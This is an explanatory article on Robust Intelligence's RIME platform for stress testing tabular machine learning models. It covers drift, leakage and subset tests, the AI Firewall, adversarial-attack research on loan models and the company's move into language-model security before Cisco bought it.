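# RIME: Robust Intelligence's platform for stress testing machine learning models

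## What RIME was and which model failures it was meant to catch

The Robust Intelligence Model Engine (RIME) was a software platform for finding faults in machine learning models, which are programs that learn from past examples to predict outcomes. Robust Intelligence, a San Francisco company founded by Yaron Singer and Kojin Oshiba in 2019, sold it to firms that relied on such models for tasks such as screening payments or pricing insurance. RIME ran automated tests on a model before the firm put it to use. Afterwards, it filtered the data going into the model and repeated the tests as new data came in. Cisco, an American networking equipment maker, bought Robust Intelligence in 2024. By then the company had turned to the security of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

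### Why a good test score was not enough

Suppose a bank uses a model to catch card fraud. The model takes each payment as a row of named columns, called features, such as the amount, the merchant's country and the age of the account, and returns a score. A model that takes this kind of input is called a tabular model. The bank's data scientists train it on past payments whose outcome they know, holding some back to test it. The model catches 90 of every 100 frauds in the held-out payments. Some months after launch, a supplier changes its software, and the merchant's country is now missing from one payment in five. On those payments the model catches only 40 frauds in 100. If fraud is equally common in both groups, the overall rate drops to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40, or 80 in 100. The system keeps running without an error, so the bank may not notice the drop until cardholders complain.

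In general, if *a* is the catch rate on sound rows, *b* the catch rate on faulty rows, and *p* the share of frauds that fall in faulty rows, the catch rate in use is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. Testing on a held-out set with no faulty rows measures *a* but gives no information about *b* or *p*, and a larger set of the same sort only measures *a* more precisely. The formula also covers a change of customers. If the bank starts issuing cards to students, and the training data had none, *p* is the students' share of the fraud and *b* is the model's catch rate on that share.

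Robust Intelligence built its case for RIME on the gap between how models are developed and how they are used. In the *Product Overview* that opens the manual, the company observed that data scientists spend most of their effort on development and judge a model mainly by its performance on clean, held-out data. Once the model is in use, they no longer control how other staff pass data into it and have no oversight of the larger systems around it. Even a model that is used correctly can get worse without any visible sign, because the world changes.

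The company's own examples involved simple data problems. When it announced its second large funding round, Robust Intelligence described a class of fraud models, used by vendors, whose results changed entirely depending on whether one alphabetical feature was capitalised. The capitalisation varied because the data came from several sources that wrote the same thing slightly differently, not because anyone had tampered with it. Singer gave a similar example in *The man who’s restoring common logic to artificial intelligence*, an interview with the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist: an insurer's model takes a customer's age as input, someone enters a year of birth, and the model prices a policy for a customer aged 1,985, an error a clerk would spot at once.

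Singer also told Calcalist that Robust Intelligence's software could have detected the failure of Zillow's pricing model in advance. Zillow, a US property company, had just closed its house-buying business after that failure. Singer said the model relied on data from before the Covid-19 pandemic, but offered no results from running the software on Zillow's data. By Singer's account, houses stayed on the market longer during the pandemic. A program can easily detect such a shift, but it is harder to know whether the shift makes the price estimates wrong, and by how much.

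Changes like these, in the data or in its relation to the outcome, are called drift. To detect drift and malformed inputs, RIME compared two datasets supplied by the customer, an evaluation set and a reference set that served as the standard of what was normal. A later Robust Intelligence manual defines the reference set as clean training data and the evaluation set as held-out data similar to what the model will receive in production (live use). The weakness of this method is that faults in the reference set become part of the standard. For example, if the country column was already half empty in training, an empty cell looks normal.

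The customer could also give RIME access to the model through a short file containing a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. RIME treated the model as a black box. It altered inputs, ran them through the function and recorded the predictions, so it could work with a model built in any framework. Labels, the correct answers for the data, were optional. Without them, RIME could still check the data and the spread of the predictions, but it could not measure how often the model was right.

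### The company behind it

Singer became interested in unreliable predictions during doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley, and at an early start-up there that used algorithms to decide what to pay people for posting advertisements on social media. The system kept giving wrong answers. According to Warner, in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile that the venture capital firm Sequoia published about its own investment, Singer traced the problem to using predictions as inputs to a second computation. A route planner, for instance, first predicts how long each street will take and then computes the fastest path. The second step treats the predicted times as true, so errors in them undermine the answer. Singer went on to study the theoretical limits of such algorithms as a professor at Harvard, where Oshiba, then an undergraduate, got special permission to join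 Singer's graduate seminar. The two wrote papers together before starting the company.

In October 2020 Robust Intelligence announced its first $14 million in funding. Global Venturing reported at the time that the company had 15 staff and 10 clients and made tools to prevent malicious attacks on firms' AI models. According to Shulman (2021), in *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global*, Sequoia led both a $3 million seed round before the pandemic and an $11 million Series A in March 2020.

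The count of ten clients is hard to reconcile with Sequoia's own profile. Warner writes that the first sale, to the travel company Expedia, came in September 2020, only a month before the announcement, when the product did not yet exist. The founders had shown Expedia a mock-up made in a design program. Three months before delivery was due, seven of the twelve staff resigned, discouraged that a year and a half of work had won only one customer. The remaining five shipped the software on time. Perhaps most of the ten clients were running trials or unpaid pilots, though neither account gives that explanation.

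By December 2021 the company had raised $30 million in a round led by the investment firm Tiger Global and joined by the earlier investors Sequoia, Harpoon and Engineering Capital. Shulman put the workforce at around 50. The sales pitch had also shifted from deliberate attacks towards accidental errors, which RIME in its mature form was largely meant to catch. A year earlier, according to OODA Loop's summary of a report in the magazine *WIRED*, Singer had demonstrated a program that altered a cheque, as a fraudster might, so that a commercial scanning algorithm misread it. Expedia, however, had valued RIME perhaps more for quality assurance than for security, and the company's 2021 announcement focused on errors involving capital letters and mismatched sources.

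### The parts of the product

The manual placed each part of RIME at a point in a model's working life.

- **AI Stress Testing** belonged to development. It ran a large set of ready-made checks, each for one kind of failure, and graded what it found by severity.
- **AI Firewall** stood directly in front of the model in production. It examined each row before inference, the moment at which the model makes its prediction, and could flag the row, block it or fill in a bad value.
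- **AI Continuous Testing** came after inference. It applied the stress tests again and again to logs of production data and alerted the customer when something changed.

An earlier edition of Robust Intelligence's *Product Overview* lists two core products, stress testing and the firewall, and treats continuous testing as one of the firewall's two modes. The later edition makes continuous testing a third core product. Neither edition is dated, but other pages suggest the change came around January 2022. SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021) still described a platform of two tools in December 2021. A company blog post from the following month, *Head in the Clouds* (2022), listed stress testing, continuous testing and the firewall side by side.

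RIME later gained a fourth part, "Compliance Management", which has its own heading in Robust Intelligence's *RIME v18 Release Note* alongside testing and the firewall. It included tests for bias and a generator of model cards, which are downloadable reports of a model's test results. The release note does not call it a fourth core product, and the change was partly repackaging, since the cards used results that the other parts had already produced.

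RIME handled three kinds of data. Tables headed the list, with four tasks:

- binary classification, such as fraud or no fraud
- classification into more than two classes
- regression, which predicts a number
- learning to rank, which puts items in order

For text, RIME tested models that sort documents into categories or pick out names. For images, it tested models that label a whole picture or locate objects within one. The depth of testing differed among tabular, text and image models. The v18 release extended the bias tests to all four tabular tasks, but the release note lists none for text or images.

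### On the customer's servers or the company's

Robust Intelligence built a version of RIME, called RIME Teams, to run on customers' own infrastructure. As the company explained in the January 2022 post, many customers would not send data outside their own network, such as the payment records needed to test a fraud model. Customers also wanted to run RIME in different ways, some every night and some inside existing data pipelines, and a local installation worked with the security and logging systems they already had. The company said it could set up RIME Teams in less than two hours. A lighter version, RIME Lite, ran on a data scientist's own computer and was mainly for trials.

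The manual later listed the two options as RIME Enterprise and RIME Cloud. Enterprise ran in the customer's private cloud and kept data and test results in the customer's storage. Cloud ran in Robust Intelligence's private cloud and stored the results there, but the customer could keep the input data in its own storage. Both included all the main features. A Cloud trial lasted 14 days and allowed 15 test runs a day, each with up to 5 gigabytes of data.

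The v18 release added a compromise, at first as a beta, in which the customer installed only the component that ran the tests (the company called it the data plane). Robust Intelligence hosted the rest, including the web interface and the records about each test. Models and data stayed with the customer, and the company took over much of the maintenance.

### From RIME to Cisco AI Defense

Robust Intelligence still used the name RIME in *Welcome to RIME!*, its beta manual for version 2.0. In the manual for the finished version, it gave the platform the company's own name and listed two key features, stress testing and continuous testing, without mentioning the firewall. In a later manual, it still included tabular models, added question answering to the list of tasks, and replaced continuous testing with "Scheduled Stress Testing", which ran the same tests hourly, daily or weekly.

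The business had meanwhile shifted toward language models. In January 2023, according to Warner, a consulting firm that was about to sign a seven-figure contract called Singer with doubts. Its chief executive had returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the talk was all about language models, and wondered whether Robust Intelligence's products still mattered. Other customers also paused their spending. Oshiba and two engineers set out to build a firewall for language models within six weeks, and within six months the whole company was working on such protections. Robust Intelligence later presented its platform as two components, AI Validation, which tested models for weaknesses, and AI Protection, which guarded applications in use. The threats it named included prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a language model reads, so the company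 was again working on attacks after its earlier shift to accidents.

Cisco announced in August 2024 that it would buy Robust Intelligence. An update to Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024) gives 24 September as the completion date, although a later Cisco page gives October. The companies did not disclose the price at the time; Warner puts Cisco's bid at $400 million. Cisco credits Robust Intelligence with a founding role in Cisco AI Defense, its product for securing AI systems.

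Whether Cisco still sells testing for tabular models is less clear, but its documents strongly suggest that it does not. The AI Defense data sheet, which Cisco updated on 21 May 2026, describes protection for generative models, the applications built on them, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It does not mention tabular models. The instructions for running a test are stronger evidence because they show what the software can accept. Cisco's *Validate AI Models and Applications*, a user guide from July 2025, requires the customer to supply a request template with a slot for a text prompt and to specify where the model's text answer appears in the reply. The test result is the percentage of attacks that the model blocked. Cisco's *Start AI Validation*, the technical reference for programmers, has settings for the size of the prompt collection and the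 language of the test, but no field for a reference set or an evaluation set. A fraud model that takes a row of columns and returns a score does not fit this procedure.

Cisco's contract terms of September 2025, *Offer Description AI Defense*, could be read to cover tabular models, because they define an "AI Application" as software with any AI or machine learning model as a core component, which would include a fraud system. But they describe the validation service as testing with attack prompts, so the broad definition is probably there to set the price, which depends on the number of applications. The validation product that Cisco documents in 2025 and 2026 is built for models that read and write text, though none of these documents announces an end to tabular testing or explains what happened to former RIME customers' installations.

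## Stress tests before a model is deployed

A stress-testing run started from a configuration file that pointed RIME to two tables of data, the reference set and the evaluation set. Robust Intelligence's tutorial for new users, *Validating Your Model with AI Stress Testing*, uses the example of a model built on US census records that sorts people into two income classes. The user launched the run with one command and read the results in a web browser. Only the two tables were required. The company recommended adding labels and the model's predictions as extra columns, and said that giving RIME the model itself allowed the most thorough analysis.

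### What each omission ruled out

Without labels, as already mentioned, RIME could not measure accuracy. The manual's introduction, Robust Intelligence's *RIME overview*, sets out what remained when the customer did not supply the model:

- With the model's predictions, RIME ran most of the same tests and estimated the effect of each fault statistically.
- With neither the model nor its predictions, it ran only the tests of data quality and drift.

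A log of predictions covers only the rows the model has already received, which limits what can be tested from predictions alone. The overview does not discuss this limit. If the country cell was never empty in those rows, the log does not show how the model treats an empty one. Any test that alters a row and needs a new prediction requires access to the model. Robust Intelligence credited its estimates to "sophisticated statistical algorithms" but did not name them.

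### Results and severity

Data scientists could also run single tests from a Python notebook, and the manual shows the output of several. According to Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests*, each test returned a pass, warning, fail or skip. A failed test also had a severity of low, medium or high. The page does not define "skip", which presumably covered tests that lacked an input, such as an accuracy test without labels.

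Severity combined the fault's effect on the model with how common the fault was. The effect was measured as a change in performance or, when there were no labels, as a change in the predictions. According to the overview, faults were counted in the reference set, but in the entries for individual tests, the count is of faulty rows in the evaluation set. The second version makes more sense, since the reference set defines what is normal.

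RIME then combined the results of all tests into an aggregate severity score. The overview, the list of tests and the worked examples don't give its full formula, so a customer could not use them to recompute the score or tell whether one severe failure counted for more than ten mild ones.

An older edition of Robust Intelligence's *AI Stress Tests* shows part of the calculation. The data appear to be online payments, and the test looks for operating systems in the evaluation set that never occur in the reference set. It found nine such rows. RIME tried to measure their effect in two ways:

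- It compared the model's performance on the faulty rows with its performance on the rest. Nine rows were too few for this, as the settings required ten.
- It put unseen operating systems into a sample of ordinary rows and ran the model again. Accuracy was 97.0% before and after.

RIME therefore scored the effect on the model as 0 out of 10, but the test still failed, with low severity. A test could fail just because the data contained odd rows. On a table with hundreds of columns, a customer could get a long list of failures over rows that made no measurable difference to the model.

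### Faults already in the data and faults added on purpose

The later manual separates those two measurements into different families of tests. Abnormal-input tests find odd rows already in the evaluation set. Transformation tests insert a fault into clean rows and compare the model's performance before and after.

Robust Intelligence's *Tests*, the product's test bank, illustrates the abnormal-input and transformation tests with a column called Animal that contains only "Cat" and "Dog" in the reference set. The abnormal-input test looks for rows in the evaluation set with some other value, such as "Mouse". In the example, RIME assigns a severity if the average prediction changes by 0.03 or, when it has no labels or predictions, if "Mouse" makes up 3% of the rows. The transformation test writes unseen values into the Animal column of clean rows, so it works even if the evaluation set has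 none, and it raises a warning if performance drops.

The out-of-range tests work the same way. If ages in the reference set run from 0 to 121, the abnormal-input test flags ages such as 150 or 200 in the evaluation set, and the transformation test inserts them. Either test would cover Singer's example of the customer aged 1,985. Another pair covers the capitalisation fault that the company found in fraud models. One test looks for "uSa" where the reference set has "USA", and the other changes the capitalisation.

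In the earlier formula for the catch rate in use, (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*, an abnormal-input test estimates *p*, the share of faulty rows, and gives some idea of *b*, the model's performance on them. But faulty rows may differ from sound ones in other ways. If unseen operating systems occur mostly on new phones, and new phones attract more fraud, the test mixes the effect of the unseen value with the effect of other differences between customers. A transformation test avoids this by changing only one cell in a row. It gives a cleaner estimate of *b* for a fault that has not happened yet, but does not estimate *p*.

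Both families rely on purely statistical inferences that RIME made from the reference set. The nine rows with unseen operating systems contain seven different values, including "Mac OS X 10_11_4" and "Mac OS X 10.9", which punctuate the version number differently. Some of these values may be familiar systems in a new spelling, which would need a different fix from systems that are actually new. In the outlier test on payment amounts, RIME set the normal range at −30.13 to 4,396.23, so a payment of −20 would pass even though a clerk would question it.

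One abnormal-input test checks pairs of columns for values that rarely occur together. Suppose half the rows in the reference set have the country "US" and a fifth have Central European Time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together in 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of rows. RIME treats the pair as inconsistent if it occurs less than 2% as often as expected, which here means in less than 0.2% of rows. Such a row could come from a fraudster or a broken data feed, but it could also be legitimate, for example if an American is on holiday in Berlin.

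### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the answer that the model will not have once it is deployed. The test bank's example is a model that predicts whether a bank will grant a loan, using data with a column for whether the applicant's total debt exceeds $50,000. Through a processing error, the bank calculated that debt after paying out the loans, so the total includes any loan it granted. The model learns to associate high debt with approval. Once the model is deployed, the bank has to calculate the debt before the decision, so the pattern disappears.

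RIME looked for this with normalised mutual information, which measures how much information one column gives about another. It runs from 0 for unrelated columns to 1 for a perfect match. The test flagged a column if its score with the label was suspiciously high in the reference set and much lower in the evaluation set. In the loan example, the score was 0.3 in the reference set and 0.1 in the evaluation set.

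The comparison works only if the evaluation set is free of the error. Data scientists often make both sets by splitting one table, in which case the column would score 0.3 in both and the test would pass. Robust Intelligence acknowledged this and offered customers who did not trust their evaluation data a second test, which used only the reference set and flagged very high scores, such as 0.8. That test cannot distinguish a leak from a legitimate column that predicts well, so someone who knows how the bank collected the data still has to decide. It could also miss the original example, where the leaking column scored only 0.3.

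### Performance on part of the data

A model can perform well on average but badly on one group, like the student cardholders in the earlier fraud example. Subset tests divided the evaluation set by the values of one column, or by ranges for a numeric column, and compared the model's performance on each part with its performance on the whole set. The same comparison served as a fairness test when applied to a column such as sex or race.

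The worked example in Robust Intelligence's later edition divides 10,000 rows by device type. Positive rows are those the model should catch, presumably frauds.

| Device type | Rows | Positive rows | Accuracy | Positive rows caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 947 | 107 | 92.93% | 45 (42%) |
| Desktop | 1,504 | 100 | 94.61% | 26 (26%) |
| None recorded | 7,549 | 163 | 97.88% | 3 (2%) |
| All | 10,000 | 370 | 96.92% | 74 (20%) |

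The last column is not in the manual, but it follows from the other counts. On the mobile rows, the model made 67 errors and 50 positive predictions. If *t* of those predictions were right, the model missed 107 − *t* positive rows and raised 50 − *t* false alarms. These errors add up to 67, so *t* is 45.

Accuracy on mobile rows is 4.0 points below the overall figure, well outside the reported margin of error of 1.6 points. The test still passes because the example sets the threshold at 10 points. In the older edition, the same result from the same model and data fails with medium severity because the threshold is 0.1 points.

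A 10-point threshold is very lenient here. If the model labelled every mobile row negative, it would still be right on 840 of the 947 rows, or 88.7%. Overall accuracy would fall from 96.92% to 96.52%. The gap between overall and mobile accuracy would be about 7.8 points, so the model would pass the test while missing all 107 positive mobile rows.

RIME also tested each subset for recall, the share of positive rows that the model catches, and accuracy is described in the test bank as a "weaker" measure of bias than the two error rates. On the example's real model, a recall test would have been much more informative than an accuracy test. With the same 10-point threshold, it would flag the rows with no device recorded, where the model catches 2% of positives, compared with 20% overall. Those rows have the highest accuracy, while the mobile rows, where the model catches the most positives, have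 the lowest.

But the recall test would not necessarily flag the imagined model. That model would find only 29 of the 370 positive rows, a recall of 7.8%, and no subset's recall can be 10 points lower than that. The customer would need to set a tighter threshold or notice the low overall recall, which RIME tested separately. All these figures depend on the cut-off. RIME rounded predictions to 0 or 1 for its accuracy and recall tests, but a bank that investigated every payment scoring above 0.2, for example, would catch more fraud than the table shows.

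### Attack tests

A transformation test inserts a fault chosen in advance, whereas an attack test searches for the change that does the most damage. For each row in a sample, RIME's single-feature test tried other values in one column and kept the one that moved the prediction furthest from the true label. The test's result was the average of these movements over the sample.

Other versions limit the search differently. If ages run from 0 to 120, a bounded test might allow changes of at most 10% of that range, or 12 years. A multi-feature test might change five columns together. RIME also included HopSkipJump, a published attack that starts with an altered row the model already gets wrong, then moves it back towards the original while the model still gets it wrong. The attack needs only the model's decisions, so it suited RIME's black-box approach.

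Robust Intelligence's printed run attacks the column DeviceInfo in 10 rows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictions moved by 0.0056 on average. The warning threshold was 0.05, so the test passed. (It would also have passed at the older edition's threshold of 0.01.)

The search found no large change in those ten rows, but this is weak evidence about the rest. If one payment in 20 were easy to manipulate, a random sample of ten would miss every such payment 60% of the time. Positive rows, which a fraudster would want to disguise, make up 3.7% of the example data, so about 69% of random samples of ten would contain none. Customers could raise the sample size, but averaging could still hide large changes in a few rows. If an attacker could change the model's output by 0.9 on 5% of rows and not at all on the others, the average change would be 0.045, which still passes.

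### How realistic the attacks are

Singer and Oshiba studied attacks on financial models before they founded the company. Their 2018 paper with Sarkar and Giebisch, *Robust Classification of Financial Risk*, used 421,095 loan applications made in 2015 to LendingClub, an online lender that grades applicants from A to G. Moving to the next grade can change the interest rate by 2 to 5 percentage points, so applicants have a reason to adjust their figures. The researchers had no access to LendingClub's own model, so they trained a neural network to predict the grades. It was right 94.46% of the time.

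They then altered the 44 numeric columns with several published attacks. An average change of 1.3% per feature made the network misclassify 95% of applications. They also devised a simpler attack that needs no knowledge of the network's internals. It finds the one or two columns that most often change the grade when altered, then shifts them by a fixed percentage. Altering only the loan-to-income ratio worked quite well, and an applicant could do that by rounding their income. RIME's single-feature test resembles this simpler attack, but it searches for a new value for each row separately.

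Sarkar and colleagues also tried to repair the model by training it on original and altered data together. After each round, they gave more weight to the kind of alteration that caused the most errors. They aimed to minimise the largest loss, written as min<sub>*h*</sub> max<sub>*i*</sub> *L<sub>i</sub>*(*h*), where *h* is the model and *L<sub>i</sub>* is its loss under alteration *i*. Accuracy under the worst alteration rose from 50% to 70%.

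The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any wrong grade, including a worse one, which no applicant would seek. The altered columns also include the applicant's credit score, which comes from a credit bureau, not the applicant. The researchers left it to future work to determine which changes are feasible.

Later research has taken up that question. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked nine kinds of model on three datasets, one of them also from LendingClub. Each altered loan application had to satisfy nine rules that hold for genuine ones. The attack first followed the model's gradients where it could, then used a genetic search to look for rows that fooled the model, stayed close to the original and obeyed the rules. The researchers measured the share of positive cases that each model still classified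 correctly:

| Model, on LendingClub data | Before the attack | After |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% | 10.3% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 64.6% | 27.5% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% | 52.6% |
| TabPFNv2 (pretrained for tables) | 59.7% | 9.0% |

So the weakness remains when the altered rows have to be plausible, though its size varies greatly from one model to another. Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the model, which few loan applicants have. But altered rows built against a different neural network also lowered XGBoost's score to 10.2%, about as low as in the direct attack. The attacker would still need similar data to train the substitute network.

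Limits on the size of a change are a poor guide to realism in tables. Researchers developed them for images, where a small enough change to each pixel is invisible. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), which compares five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, points out that a person can easily spot a changed value in a table. It therefore also measures how many columns an attack changes, how far it moves the row, whether the result is a statistical outlier, and whether the attack disturbs columns that normally vary little. RIME's 10% bound has the same weakness as the image limits. A twelve-year change in age is noticeable, and if incomes in the data run up to $5 million, 10% of the range is $500,000.

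An attack that ignores the structure of a table can also produce rows that could not exist. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran HopSkipJump, the attack RIME included, against a model that detects network intrusions. It changed 81.8% of the predictions on 1,000 rows, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that can only hold 0 or 1. After the researchers discounted unrealistic rows, the figure was 0.12%. A version of HopSkipJump that converted the altered rows back into valid ones changed 42.9%, and an attack designed for tables changed 89.2%.

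Unrealistic attacks can therefore make a model look weaker or stronger than it is. The 81.8% consists mostly of failures that no attacker could cause. With those excluded, the model's worst-case robustness score was 73 out of 100, whereas realistic attacks lowered it to 13. This was one model with four input columns, so the numbers may not carry over to a bank's fraud system, but the problem applies to any table with categories. Robust Intelligence's entry for HopSkipJump mentions no rules for keeping rows valid.

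RIME's single-feature test was safer in this respect because, in the manual's example, it chose ages from the range already observed. Each value was therefore possible on its own, though not always in combination with the rest of the row. Outsiders can change some columns more easily than others. A fraudster can fake the device information that a browser sends, but cannot easily make a new account appear ten years old. Because the test ran on one column at a time, a bank could concentrate on the columns that outsiders control. For the other columns, a large change in the prediction still showed what a data error might do.

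## Filtering and monitoring models in use, compared with rival tools

The AI Firewall took its rules from a stress-test run. Robust Intelligence's *Protecting Your Model with AI Firewall* describes this process for a fraud model. The user ran the stress tests with access to the model, clicked "Deploy AI Firewall" in the web interface and downloaded a rule file. According to Robust Intelligence's *Tabular AI Firewall Realtime*, the file listed the columns each rule covered, the action to take and an estimate of how much the fault would change the model's performance. Users changed the actions in code, not by editing the file.

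### One payment through the firewall

The guide takes the first payment from a validation file, removes its fraud label and sets the column Count_1 to 100,000 to imitate a data fault. The firewall checked the row against its rules and returned one of four decisions:

- **Pass** let the row through without showing it in the web interface.
- **Flag** reported the row as a problem.
- **Impute** replaced the bad value.
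- **Block** rejected the row.

The firewall flagged the corrupted payment by default. Robust Intelligence's *Deploy AI Firewall Realtime* explains that a rule blocked rows by default only if RIME had found that the fault made the model raise an error. Blocking such a row lost little, since the model would have given no usable prediction anyway.

Next, the guide switches the rule for numeric outliers to "block", deletes the payment's address field and resubmits the row, which the firewall now blocks. But the row still contains the outlier, 100,000, which is enough to trigger the block, so the demonstration does not show how the firewall treats a missing address.

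Customers could choose the action for a whole rule, for certain columns or for all rules at once, according to Robust Intelligence's programming reference, *RIME AI Firewall*. A bank could therefore block payments with an impossible amount but only flag those from an unfamiliar browser. If a row broke several rules, the software returned one overall action and the number of warnings. The reference does not explain how the software chose between conflicting actions.

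When it announced its $30 million funding round, Robust Intelligence said a data scientist could integrate the firewall "with a single line of code". In the guide, checking a row takes one line, but the user first has to run the stress tests, download the rules and write set-up code that connects to a server and supplies the prediction function. The guide's code also returns the decision to the customer's program, which presumably had to stop a blocked row from reaching the model.

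### The cost of a wrong block or replacement

A blocked payment has no fraud score, but the bank still has to accept it, decline it or send it to staff for review. Suppose a review costs $10 and always reaches the right answer, while a wrong decision by the model costs $200. Blocking a type of payment then saves money only if the model is wrong on more than 5% of such payments. In the earlier example of unseen operating systems, the model was wrong on only 3%, so reviewing those payments would cost $10 each and save $6 on average.

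A wrong replacement is harder to notice, because the altered row looks normal and the model scores it as usual. In Singer's insurer example, suppose the customer was born in 1950 and someone enters that year as the age. If the firewall replaces 1,950 with a typical age of 40, the model quotes a price for someone more than thirty years younger than the customer. A block would have forced somebody to correct the entry. In fraud detection, a fraudster who knew that the firewall replaced impossible values with typical ones could exploit this by sending an impossible value on purpose. Neither firewall guide explains how RIME chose the replacement.

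Flagging avoids both drawbacks, but the model still scores the faulty row. With the default settings, the firewall therefore worked mostly as an alarm. This matches SiliconANGLE's 2021 description of a tool that notifies software teams when a model has a problem.

### Shifts that no single row reveals

Some changes can't be detected from any single row. If the typical payment doubles from $60 to $120, nearly every payment still falls inside the normal range in RIME's outlier example, so the firewall lets it through. The firewall may also let through payments from the bank's first student cardholders, since each payment may look ordinary.

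Continuous testing was meant to catch these changes by looking at many rows together. Robust Intelligence's *Monitoring Your Model with AI Firewall* describes customers uploading production data with the model's predictions and a column of timestamps. RIME split the data into slices and compared each one with the reference set from the original stress-test run. In the example, each slice covered one day, and a customer could upload four weeks of data at once. Robust Intelligence's later manual page, *Monitor Models with Continuous Tests*, describes customers scheduling the tests and receiving alerts.

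Comparing every slice with the same reference set makes slow changes easier to detect. If payments grow by 0.2% a day, no day differs much from the one before, but after a year the typical payment has roughly doubled. Shorter slices allow earlier warning but contain fewer rows, so chance affects them more. Daily slices can also differ from the reference set just because people shop differently on Sundays.

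### Measuring drift with the population stability index

For most of its drift tests, RIME used the population stability index (PSI). It compares the share of rows in each category before and after:

PSI = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (*q<sub>i</sub>* − *p<sub>i</sub>*) ln(*q<sub>i</sub>*/*p<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of category *i* in the reference set and *q<sub>i</sub>* is its share in the new data. If all shares stay the same, the index is 0. Both factors have the same sign, so any change in a share adds a positive amount. For a numeric column, the software must first group the values into ranges.

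Robust Intelligence's manual gives the example of a column called isLoggedIn. Its two values occur 100 and 200 times in the reference set, and 25 and 150 times in the new data.

| Value | Reference share *p* | New share *q* | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100/300 = 0.333 | 25/175 = 0.143 | 0.161 |
| Second | 200/300 = 0.667 | 150/175 = 0.857 | 0.048 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.209 |

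The manual gives 0.201, which is apparently a small mistake. Either figure exceeds the example's threshold of 0.1, so the test fails. The firewall would have passed all 175 new rows on this column because both values are familiar.

PSI measures the size of a difference without accounting for the number of rows, so the manual is misleading when it describes PSI as a measure of how statistically significant a difference is. Even if nothing has changed, chance produces an average PSI of about (*k* − 1)(1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *k* is the number of categories, *n* the number of reference rows and *m* the number of new rows. This average is only 0.009 in the example, but for a column with 50 categories, a very large reference set and 500 new rows, it is about 0.098, almost enough to fail the test. RIME ran the feature tests only on columns with "sufficiently many samples", but the manual does not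 give the minimum.

The test for missing values has the opposite weakness. It uses a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a difference by chance if nothing had changed. In the manual's example, the share of missing values rises from 100 in 2,000 to 100 in 1,500, and the test fails because the p-value, 0.0425, is below the threshold of 0.05. With a million rows in each set, the test would also fail if the share rose from 5.0% to 5.1%, though that change would hardly matter to most models.

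### Why drift need not mean lost accuracy

Suppose a model is right on 80% of rows with the first value of isLoggedIn and 95% of rows with the second. Its accuracy rises from 90.0% on the reference set to 92.9% on the new data, where the second value is more common. If the two percentages are swapped, accuracy falls from 85.0% to 82.1%. The PSI is 0.209 in both cases.

RIME's tests for drift in single columns based severity partly on the drift's estimated effect on the model. Its tests for drift in labels and predictions used only the size of the shift. In one example, with cut-offs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a PSI of 0.201 for the predictions counts as a medium-severity failure, whether or not the predictions have become worse.

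Accuracy can also fall without drift in the inputs. If fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, the columns may keep the same distributions while more of the ordinary-looking payments are fraudulent. RIME could check for this by testing whether the correlation between a column and the label had changed, but only once the customer had labels. The manual's example for that test contradicts itself. A correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the test fails, even though the p-value of 0.15 is above the 0.05 threshold for a significant change.

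### Estimating accuracy without labels

A bank may wait weeks for cardholders to report fraud, so the labels needed to measure accuracy arrive late. To fill the gap, RIME included average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method proposed by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A model that sorts rows into classes gives each class a probability, and the largest of these is its confidence. RIME's version of ATC worked in three steps:

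1. Measure the model's accuracy on the labelled reference set. In the manual's example it is 85%, so the error rate is 15%.
2. Find the confidence cutoff that leaves 15% of the reference rows below it.
3. Apply the same cutoff to the new rows. If 55% of them are above it, the estimated accuracy is 55%.

ATC can estimate accuracy correctly even when the model gets some rows above the cutoff wrong. Suppose the model gets 150 of 1,000 reference rows wrong, and 150 rows fall below the cutoff. If the model gets 90 of those below the cutoff wrong and 60 right, its other 60 mistakes must be above it. The estimate is still correct because the 60 right answers below the cutoff offset the 60 mistakes above it. The estimate stays accurate on new data as long as these two groups remain equal in size.

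They often do, at least roughly. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on images and text and compared it with several other methods. One of these adjusts the known accuracy by the change in the model's average confidence, which RIME also tracked in a separate test. For the image sets below, they estimated accuracy with each method and checked it against the true labels. The figures are average errors in percentage points, without recalibration of the model's confidence. The last two rows give the range over four datasets.

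| Change in the images | Change in average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts in ImageNet, such as newly collected photographs | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Altered or newly collected images of familiar subgroups | 14.4–21.6 | 4.6–10.9 |
| Images of subgroups absent from training | 31.7–36.8 | 13.6–21.7 |

ATC was clearly the better method, but it did worst on new subgroups, which is what the bank faced with its first student cardholders. With estimates off by 14 to 22 points on average, the bank could not tell whether the model was still safe to use. Garg and colleagues did not test tabular models, so their results are only indirect evidence about fraud or credit data.

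They also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift. Two banks could have identical new payments and predictions, but more fraud among the ordinary-looking payments at one of them. Without labels, any method must give both banks the same estimate, which will be wrong for at least one. Every estimate therefore depends on some assumption about what has changed.

Garg and colleagues describe a simple case in which ATC overestimates accuracy because an informative feature covers a narrower range in the new data. In the earlier example, ATC would overestimate accuracy if the 60 rows that the model got right with low confidence disappeared. The model would be right on 790 of the remaining 940 rows, for a true accuracy of 84.0%. But only 90 rows would be below the cutoff, so ATC would estimate 90.4%.

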